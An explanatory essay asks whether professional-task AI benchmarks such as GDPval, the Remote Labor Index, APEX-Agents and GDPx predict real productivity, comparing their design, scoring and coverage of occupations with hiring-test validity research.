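# Do Professional-Task Benchmarks Predict Real Productivity, and Who Should Run Them?

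## What is a professional-task benchmark, and what would it have to predict?

A professional-task benchmark scores artificial intelligence (AI) systems on a fixed set of tasks modelled on paid work, such as writing a legal memo, building a financial model, editing a video or changing a program's code. These benchmarks multiplied from 2025 onwards, and people often read the scores as a sign of what AI is worth to the economy. But high scores may not mean that anybody gets more work done, and the organisation that runs the test may have a stake in which model wins. A test can have either of these problems without the other.

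GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a good example of such a test. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes one GDPval task. The model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to send a price quote to a prospective client. It receives the client's request and an Excel sheet of prices, and it hands back an Excel file. The quote must meet certain World Health Organization standards, which the model has to find on the web. The model cannot ask the client questions or submit a second draft.

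A professional from the same occupation then ranks that file against one that a human expert made for the same request, without being told which is which. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, since graders could sometimes guess a model from its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The usual headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the grader ranks the AI deliverable (the finished product the task asks for) above the professional's or level with it. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so the rate depends a fair amount on the graders' taste.

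Older AI tests looked more like exams. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) justifies moving beyond such tests on the grounds that few people answer exam questions for a living. Adoption rates and growth figures show the effects of a technology only after it has spread, so Patwardhan and colleagues also wanted a measure, GDPval, that would show economic relevance earlier. GDPval is therefore a kind of forecast, which raises the question of what outcomes it should predict.

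### From a score to productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. If a sales team produces 100 quotes in 400 hours, AI raises its productivity only if the team produces more quotes in those hours, or the same number in fewer. A win-or-tie rate doesn't measure output or hours. For a high rate to lead to higher productivity, the AI's quotes have to be good enough to send, account managers have to use the tool, the tool has to save time even after its work is checked, and the firm has to turn the saved time into output. Enough firms have to do this before national figures change.

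A grader's preference doesn't establish whether the quote is good enough to send. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate deliverables from OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 percent that were catastrophic, a class that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Plenty of the losing work was therefore usable. A file can also beat one professional's attempt and still not be what the client needs. The benchmark's requests are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length on average, dropping hints such as where in the files to find the data. The requests a real account manager receives are probably more like the shortened prompts.

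Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. The equipment maker might keep its prices in software that the model cannot open, or forbid staff to share client records with an outside service. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, personally identifiable information or communication between people, so its scores don't measure some of the most likely obstacles to adoption.

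On time saved, the GDPval paper offers some arithmetic, and it is worth following. Let *H* be the time an expert needs unaided, *M* the model's running time, *R* the time the expert spends reviewing what the model produced, and *w* the model's win rate. Suppose the expert tries the model once and does the whole task by hand whenever the result falls short. The expected time is then

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

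On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than the experts, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39 percent. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which reduces the speed-up from 90 to 1.12. For the older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 percent, the speed-up was 0.87, so the expert would have been quicker without it.

Under this formula, a model breaks even when *w* × *H* equals *M* + *R*, which on these averages means a win rate of about 28 percent. Review time keeps the speed-up below four, because even a model that won every comparison would leave 109 minutes of checking. If review takes as long as before, the speed-up is about 1.5 at a win rate of 60 percent, which Brand and Burnham report for GPT-5.2 Pro as of February 2026.

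This is a calculation from grading data; nobody timed account managers at work. It understates the model's benefit in some respects, because professionals also review their own and each other's work, and people get faster at checking a tool they know. But it also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and leaves out the added harm from catastrophic ones, which favors the model.

If the account manager does save that time, and quotes take up a fifth of the working week, a speed-up of 1.12 frees about 2 percent of the week, or some 50 minutes. The firm gains if those minutes lead to more sales, but they won't if the bottleneck is the warehouse or the client's purchasing committee. OpenAI concedes that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored very high, the professions would remain and people would spend more of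 their time planning, delegating and checking.

National productivity counts the output and hours of every firm, including the many whose work is mostly physical. Some firms' gains are also offset by other firms' losses. If a manufacturer wins a hospital contract from a rival by writing better quotes, its sales rise and the rival's fall, but the total number of hospital beds sold stays the same.

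None of this makes the scores worthless. A loose link can still be a link, and how loose it is can be measured.

### Validity and correlation

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they test for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, uses their terms. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For GDPval, the question would be whether the win-or-tie rate reflects an ability to do professional work or, in part, skill at making attractive slides. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast an outcome outside the test. A typing test may measure typing very well but be useless for predicting who will make a good lawyer.

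AI researchers have mostly skipped the question. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they tend to report benchmark results as if these were the abilities themselves, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems is taken to have mathematical ability.

The standard measure of predictive validity is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is the average, across people, of each person's test score multiplied by their later performance, with both expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the two measures fall on a rising straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in performance that a straight-line prediction from the test accounts for, so an *r* of .5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

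A correlation depends only on relative position, so adding ten points to everyone's score does not change *r*. It can help an employer choose between two candidates without showing that either is any good. This matters for AI because the headline claims are about the level of performance ("as good as a professional in half of cases") at least as much as the ranking.

### What hiring tests can and cannot lend to AI

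The nearest human equivalent of a professional-task benchmark is the work-sample test. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) defines this as a test in which applicants perform a selection of actual tasks similar to those of the job. They do so under standard conditions, and experts in the occupation help design the scoring. For example, an employer might ask applicants for an account manager job to draft a price quote.

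For a long time, the accepted figure for how well work sample tests predict job performance, usually measured by a supervisor's rating, was .54. It comes from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff and ranked work samples highest. Sackett and three co-authors revised the whole list in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares the two sets of estimates, shows that the figure for work samples fell to .33.

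| Selection method | *r*, 1998 estimate | *r*, 2022 estimate | Variation accounted for (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 18% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 16% |
| Work-sample test | .54 | .33 | 11% |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | 10% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 4% |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | under 1% |

Much of the 2022 revision concerns a statistical adjustment for range restriction. Employers hire only some applicants, so the people whose performance researchers can observe differ less from one another than the applicants did, which lowers *r*. Sackett and his co-authors argued that earlier reviews had corrected for this far too generously. The estimate for work samples fell because the underlying studies were different, not because of the adjustment, which Schmidt and Hunter note they could not make for those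 data. The .54 came from a 1984 analysis that left no record of which studies it had used. Roth and colleagues collected the evidence again under stricter rules and found a raw correlation of .26, or .33 after correcting for error in the performance measures.

They found faults in the older literature that anyone validating a benchmark can learn from. An influential early review had counted written knowledge tests as work samples. Some studies had dropped the middle third of scorers, which inflates *r*. In others, the people rating job performance already knew the test results or had given the test themselves. Six such correlations averaged .69, more than double the figure from studies without these faults.

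Even the .33 estimate is uncertain. It varies between settings, and Sackett and colleagues put the lower end of the plausible range at .21. Only one of the correlations that Roth and colleagues gathered came from job applicants. The rest came from people already in the job, so the word "prediction" slightly overstates what they show. Oh and colleagues have disputed the 2022 choices about range restriction. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and his co-authors reply that they favour correcting wherever the necessary information exists. If some restriction went uncorrected, the true value for work samples is somewhat above .33.

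If test scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of .33 means that the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. At .54 it would be 68 percent. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the yearly gain per hire over random hiring as *r* times the standard deviation of the value that workers produce times the average standardised test score of those hired. They put that standard deviation at no less than 40 percent of salary, or at least $16,000 in a $40,000 job. If the people hired score one standard deviation above the applicant pool, a test with *r* = .33 is worth about $5,300 per hire per year. That is a good return on an afternoon's testing, and it is also the best argument for professional-task benchmarks. Tests tied to a specific job tend to predict performance better than tests of general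 traits, and GDPval's tasks are at least samples of the work.

The coefficient itself does not transfer to AI models, though, partly because hiring provides much of what turns a good score into output. A new account manager gets a login, learns the firm's procedures and does the entire job, including the parts the test didn't cover. An AI model with a good score comes with none of this.

A work sample also predicts well partly because a person's strengths tend to go together. Schmidt and Hunter report a correlation of .38 between work-sample scores and general mental ability, so a good work sample is also evidence of the candidate's general ability. A person who gets every figure right in a client report can also be relied on to notice black squares all over its pages. GPT-5 was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors in the tests by Patwardhan and colleagues, yet stray black squares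 appeared in more than half of the PDFs it made, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A longer prompt that told it to inspect its own pages removed the squares, reduced the PowerPoint figure to 64 percent and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had nearly the reverse profile, strong on layout and weaker than GPT-5 on plain text. Later models may not have these particular faults, but inferring a model's performance on the untested part of a job from the tested part still requires separate evidence, whereas a century of experience with people supports that inference for a person.

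Applicants can rehearse for a work-sample test, and Sackett and colleagues consider this an advantage, because someone who practises drafting quotes usually gets better at the job. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. We can be much less certain than with a person that such a gain extends to work outside the test.

Benchmark researchers also have far fewer data points than hiring researchers, who can correlate scores with performance across thousands of workers. GDPval's first results covered seven models, four of them from OpenAI, and OpenAI's newer models scored higher than its older ones. With so few models, almost anything else that rose between 2024 and 2025 would correlate with the scores, even if it was unrelated to them. To test predictive validity convincingly, researchers would have to give comparable workers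 different models at the same time and measure what they get done.

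## How are the leading benchmarks built and scored?

As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 88 percent on one professional-task benchmark and 12 percent on another. The two benchmarks differ in where their tasks come from, what counts as success and how the work is graded. Those design choices affect what a score could predict.

### GDPval

OpenAI used national economic statistics to choose the occupations covered by GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn the most. To identify digital occupations, they had the language model GPT-4o label every task listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks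 were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced a list of 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

The researchers then recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14) and screened them with a video interview, a background check and a quiz. These professionals wrote requests based on their own work, attached the files needed and supplied a finished deliverable. They matched each request to an O*NET task so that the set would cover most of the tasks listed for the occupation. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, with revisions between reviews.

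The result was 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five per occupation and based the first scores on those 220. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's version, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, which gives people a reason to look for cheaper graders. OpenAI chose occupations by total pay but gave each the same number of tasks, so occupations with larger wage bills count no more in the score.

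Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, in September 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent. The newest figures come from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write test tasks and also sells training data. The leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3 percent on 213 of the public tasks. The leaderboard is undated, but it includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. It gives no grading method for the 88.3 percent figure, which may not mean that human experts rated the model's work as good as a professional's on 88 percent of tasks.

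Mercor has extended GDPval with 132 tasks of its own. Opus 5.5 drops to 75.8 percent on the new tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 drops from 86.6 to 68.7 percent. The new tasks may simply be harder, but the public tasks have been online for over a year, and some of the gap could come from the models having been trained on them.

### Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, started from individual jobs instead of statistics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid people an average of $41 for a sample of work they had already done. 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects. The team threw out those that were incomplete, needed contact with a client or came in formats that evaluators could not open. After adding some from elsewhere,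 it had 240 projects, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Ten are public, and the other 230 form a private test set, which the designers keep unpublished so that developers can't train models on it.

Each project has a brief, the client's input files and a human professional's finished work. In one, the client wants to see their emerald-cut engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone. The freelancer has to deliver a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some much larger jobs pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

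Human evaluators put the AI deliverable next to the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. It satisfies the brief less well or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects with verdict 2 or 3, by majority vote of three evaluators. This rule is stricter than GDPval's, because a GDPval grader can prefer the better of two poor files. Mazeika and colleagues first tried marking each project against a list of required points, but found that a design could satisfy the list and still fall short of professional standards.

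They also report two measures in money. "Dollars earned" adds up what the human professionals charged for the projects the AI completed, so an animation counts for more than a logo. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the whole bundle of projects would get cheaper if the client always used the cheapest producer whose work was good enough:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs).

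The human costs total $143,991. If AI does a $200 job acceptably for $10, the client saves $190 and autoflation rises by about 0.13 percentage points.

### APEX-Agents

Mercor's own test, described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), puts the model in a simulated workplace cluttered with files. To create these workplaces, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a project. Each person had a role, such as partner or analyst, and one played the customer. Everything they produced, including emails, research, spreadsheets and slide decks, became part of the workplace. There are 33 workplaces, with an average of 166 files each.

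The experts then wrote 480 tasks, split evenly between investment banking, consulting and corporate law, that an agent can solve only with those files. An agent is a model that uses tools over repeated steps. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, files and limits, offers 63 tools across applications such as mail, chat and spreadsheets. It blocks web search and ends the attempt after 250 steps. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent must calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of the consumer health company Kenvue, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. The answer is a single number, but the agent has to find both files and take the right figure from each. Most tasks require only a written reply, and 58 require a new or edited document, spreadsheet or presentation, so layout matters far less than in GDPval.

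Mercor grades each deliverable against a rubric, a written list of requirements, with about four per task. An AI judge, Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, marks each requirement as met or not met. It receives the task, the answer and a log of changed files, but not the agent's intermediate steps. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. Each agent tries every task eight times, and the headline score is its average pass rate.

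Gemini 3 Flash also had the best score in January 2026, 24.0 percent. On Mercor's late-2026 leaderboard Gemini 4 Carbon has 84.2 percent, but the test conditions have changed since January. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents' tools, notes that models on the public leaderboard are run at maximum reasoning effort and with the latest version of the tools, to which Mercor added sources of financial data in July. Mercor also published all 480 tasks with their rubrics and model answers, so developers could train on them, deliberately or not. Some of the 60-point rise may have come from that.

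### Agents' Last Exam and GDPx

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, tried to avoid using human markers in Agents' Last Exam, released in June 2026. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, which gave 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, though 323 still awaited quality control. The designers prefer tasks whose results a program can check. They would reject "design a role-playing game" but accept "reproduce this existing game", because a script can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. Many tasks have a precondition for scoring any points. For example, if a cutting machine's instructions would cause a collision, the score is zero, however good the rest of the work is. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, got full marks on 24.0 percent of the public tasks. It passed 38.1 percent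 of the easiest tier and none of the 38 hardest tasks.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. It has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and quantitative trading. The name mocks GDPval. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves, so they deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) add that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone its successors.

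This is a reasonable way to follow the most capable models, and GDPx may well predict AI companies' revenue better than GDPval does. It works less well as a guide to national productivity. An expensive model that speeds up chip design could earn its developer a fortune without affecting most firms, while a cheap one that saves every office clerk ten minutes a day could help most firms but earn its developer little. The choice of domains also rests on a forecast that nobody can check yet.

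Claude Opus 5.5 led SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard at launch with 12.0 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6 percent. By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

| Benchmark | Top score | Model | Date | Who ran or published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 88.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | Mercor |
| APEX-Agents | 84.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | Mercor |
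| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Published by Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% | GPT-5.5 in Codex | June 2026 | Berkeley-led team |
| GDPx | 12.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 November 2026 | SemiAnalysis |

### Ten deliverables and six headlines

These percentages have different units. For example, if a model produces ten deliverables, a grader might compare each with a professional's version, while a marker might check each against a rubric with four points.

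| Deliverable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the professional's | win | win | win | tie | tie | loss | loss | loss | loss | loss |
| Rubric points met | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The win rate is 30 percent and the win-or-tie rate is 50 percent. The model met 28 of the 40 rubric points, which is 70 percent with partial credit. Under the APEX-Agents rule, which requires every point, only deliverables 1 and 6 pass, for a score of 20 percent. Deliverable 6 met every point but lost to the professional's version, perhaps because the professional's was clearer. Deliverable 2 won despite missing at least one point.

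An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, turns head-to-head results into points. If a model wins a share *p* of its comparisons, its lead over the opponent is

400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

so odds of 10 to 1 are worth 400 points. Counting ties as half a win, the model has *p* = 0.4 and sits 70 points below the professionals. If their rating is fixed at 1,000, the model's is 930. Mazeika and colleagues set the human rating at 1,000 too, but they equate the automation rate with the chance of a win or a tie. On that convention *p* is 0.5 and the model gets exactly 1,000, level with the humans. And if it beats a rival model on eight tasks out of ten, its developer can announce a lead of 241 points without mentioning people at all.

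Real results also vary with the scoring method. In tests by Vidgen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0 percent of tasks on an average attempt, 36.7 percent at least once in eight attempts, and 13.4 percent all eight times. With partial credit, it scored 39.5. The 13.4 percent figure is the relevant one for a firm that wants to send out the work unread. If someone is there to pick out the good attempt, 36.7 percent is a better guide.

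Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 percent on average against Epoch's rubrics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. These results are compatible, but reported separately they could suggest opposite conclusions.

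### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 41.3 percent

Of the five benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index has the most useful history, because it has kept its human graders and most of its tasks have stayed private. Its published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, which makes it easier to see how many projects each rate represents.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects | Set-up |
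|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 per project |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork scaffold |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | $50, 24 hours, critic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | $50, 24 hours, critic |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150, 24 hours, critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 | High effort setting |

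The early differences, such as six projects against ten, could easily be luck. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no margins of error, but the usual 95 percent margin for a score of 15.8 percent on 240 projects is about 4.6 points either way, so the later gains are much too large to be chance.

In early July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. A score of 16.1 percent corresponds to 35 of those 218 projects. The later figure of 15.8 percent corresponds to 38 of 240, so the evaluators apparently finished the set afterward. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6 percent.

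The test conditions improved along with the models. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the new set-up. Each model works in its own developer's coding scaffold for up to 24 hours, on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when it needs one. A second agent acts as a demanding client, inspecting the deliverable and sending it back until it accepts the work or the money runs out. The evaluators say this critic improves results but don't report by how much.

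The Opus results still give a rough upper limit on how much the set-up raised the July scores. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects, twice as many as Opus 4.6. If the set-up caused that whole increase and also doubled Fable 5's score, Fable 5 would have completed about 19 projects under the older conditions, or 8 percent, which is still nearly twice the previous record. Better conditions would therefore explain at most half of Fable 5's score, and probably less, since Opus 4.8 was presumably an improvement on Opus 4.6. The share could be more than half if a stronger model benefits more from a critic, or if Fable 5 gained from its larger budget. The evaluators gave it $150 because it cost more per word and they wanted most projects to finish before the money ran out.

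Other benchmarks also suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold it runs in. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored between 19.1 and 24.0 percent in five different scaffolds, while different models in one scaffold scored between 4.3 and 21.1 percent. Sun and colleagues estimate that the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of a well-built scaffold. Scaffolds still matter, though. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4 percent in Cursor, a rival product.

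Extra time alone seems to improve scores little. Across the three difficulty tiers, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 24.0 percent after about 390 hours in Codex and 23.0 percent after about 52 hours in the team's simple scaffold. More attempts help if something can pick the best one. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0 percent of tasks on an average attempt but 40.0 percent at least once in eight attempts. A good critic can close part of that gap by choosing among the attempts.

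Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported the 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. The test presumably went through Scale's staff, since they do the grading and most of the projects are private. In Anthropic's table, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. If all three ran under the same conditions, the 20-point gap comes from the difference in models. To find how much of the rise since July also comes from the model, someone would have to run Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 in the same scaffold. Even an equal budget would not ensure equal effort, because Fable 5.2 is cheaper to use than the previous version, so the same money buys more attempts and more checking.

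How fast progress looks also depends on the scale. The best rate rose by 13 percentage points from October 2025 to July 2026, and by nearly 26 from July to November. Converted into Elo points with the formula above, those gains are about 345 and 230, so the later gain is smaller in Elo. But it took less than half as long, so the monthly pace rose on both scales.

### Why one model gets such different scores

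OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested on early versions of four of these benchmarks. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 67.0 percent on an older Mercor benchmark. GPT-5 also won or tied 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval, passed 18.3 percent of APEX-Agents tasks and completed four of the Remote Labor Index's projects, or 1.7 percent.

The two Mercor tests make the cleanest comparison, because one company wrote both and they share three professions. Part of GPT-5's drop from 67.0 to 18.3 percent could come from the APEX-Agents rule that a response must meet every rubric point. With partial credit, GPT-5 gets 32.9 percent on APEX-Agents, so the rule accounts for at most 15 of the 49 points. Differences between the tasks account for the rest. In the older test the model reads a request and writes a reply, while in APEX-Agents it has to search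 a workplace, open the right applications and copy figures from one file to another.

The way a benchmark's tasks are written can also affect its scores. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and adjust them in response, which Vidgen and colleagues describe as iterating adversarially. Those three models scored 18.3, 18.4 and 18.4 percent. The only two models that scored higher, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not used to adjust the tasks. This could be a coincidence, since Grok 4 wasn't used either and scored only 15.2 percent. But it would be odd for a small model like Flash to beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro on hard professional work, and tasks written to be difficult for Pro would help explain it.

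The Remote Labor Index is hard for other reasons. Many of its projects involve design, 3D modelling, animation or video, where the model has to operate graphical programs and judge how the result looks. When Scale Labs sorted the early failures, 46 percent were of amateurish quality, 36 percent were incomplete, such as cut-off videos, and 18 percent had broken or wrong files. Some projects had more than one of these problems. The early successes were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval. On Agents' Last Exam, a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, and agents tended to write a script instead of opening the program.

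A job that takes a person longer isn't necessarily harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human completion time rose. Models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A benchmark with long tasks can therefore be easier for AI than one with short tasks.

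Designers also choose how difficult the tasks are. APEX-Agents draws a third of its tasks from investment banking and a third from corporate law, and the best models now pass more than 80 percent of the whole set. GDPx also has finance and legal tasks, but Kan and colleagues found that practically every model scores zero on them. They sought problems that the top models solve less than a fifth of the time, so low scores were intended. The two benchmarks therefore support opposite conclusions about whether AI can do financial analysis.

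Finally, safety filters can lower a model's score. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have filters that sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, which reduces their GDPx totals. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and as Claude Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards, to approved organisations in security and biomedicine. The two versions could score differently on a biology benchmark, so an approved laboratory that relied on Fable's score could underestimate Mythos.

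## How much of real work do the tasks represent?

GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations, while O*NET lists more than 900. Even for those 44, it leaves out much of what people in the job do. A high score may therefore not carry over to the wider economy.

### Most occupations have no benchmark

The broadest count so far is Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026. Mercor took 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each prompt to every O*NET task that seemed to fit. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is. By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (5 percent) and 208 of 923 occupations (23 percent). Mercor combined these results with a language model's estimates of how workers divide their time, and concluded that Americans spend 90 percent of their working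 hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

The 23 percent figure is generous, since one task is enough for an occupation to qualify. The 208 occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, while a typical O*NET occupation has about 20 tasks in all. Coverage also differs greatly between job families:

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 | 81% |
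| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 families have no covered occupation.

The five-prompt rule is strict because GDPval's five public tasks per occupation deal with different parts of the job, so on their own they will rarely provide five prompts for the same O*NET task. But five prompts are still very few for measuring how well a model does a task. If a model succeeds on three out of five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent.

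Mercor also left out saturated benchmarks, on which the best models have little room left to improve. This makes the map a poor guide to what AI can do, because work that models have mastered can look untested. Mercor acknowledges this problem and calls its results provisional. It adds that any incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage, and that it capped the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers the figure for software in particular.

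Much of the uncovered 90 percent is physical work, which no test made of digital files could cover, but most computer-based tasks are uncovered too. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, counted 5,806 O*NET task descriptions that involve using a computer. Even if all of Mercor's 924 covered tasks were among them, they would make up only 16 percent.

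Wang and colleagues looked at the same problem in March 2026 by asking where benchmark designers put their effort. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Many were near-repeats, so they sampled 10,288 and had GPT-5 assign each to the O*NET job families and skills it involves. Two people checked 90 of the assignments, and agreement was about 90 percent. The researchers then compared the results with US employment and pay.

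Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6 percent of employment. Management work is an estimated 88 percent digital, yet it supplies only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70 percent digital and supplies 0.3 percent, and architecture and engineering is 71 percent digital and supplies 0.7 percent. The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Most of the effort goes into "getting information" and "working with computers", which make up 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when jobs are weighted by how much each skill matters in them. Very few examples involve interacting with other people, which is part of almost every job.

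Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience. It is much easier to write instructions and automatically check results for a programming task than for a manager's decision. They acknowledge that better programming could speed up work in other fields, since nearly every field uses software. But a model's score on fixing code is weak evidence of its ability to run a budget meeting.

Legal work has one of the highest shares on Mercor's map and one of the lowest in the March study. Both can be right, because the March study's 0.3 percent comes to about 58 examples, which is enough to give several occupations one covered task each. Mercor's list also includes its own corporate law tasks, which the March study did not have. The benchmarks on Mercor's list cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three jobs to a similar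 degree. Mercor finds that benchmark designers have generally started with the occupations with the largest total pay. That order is sensible for anyone interested in national productivity, but it leaves out many smaller, middle-income office occupations.

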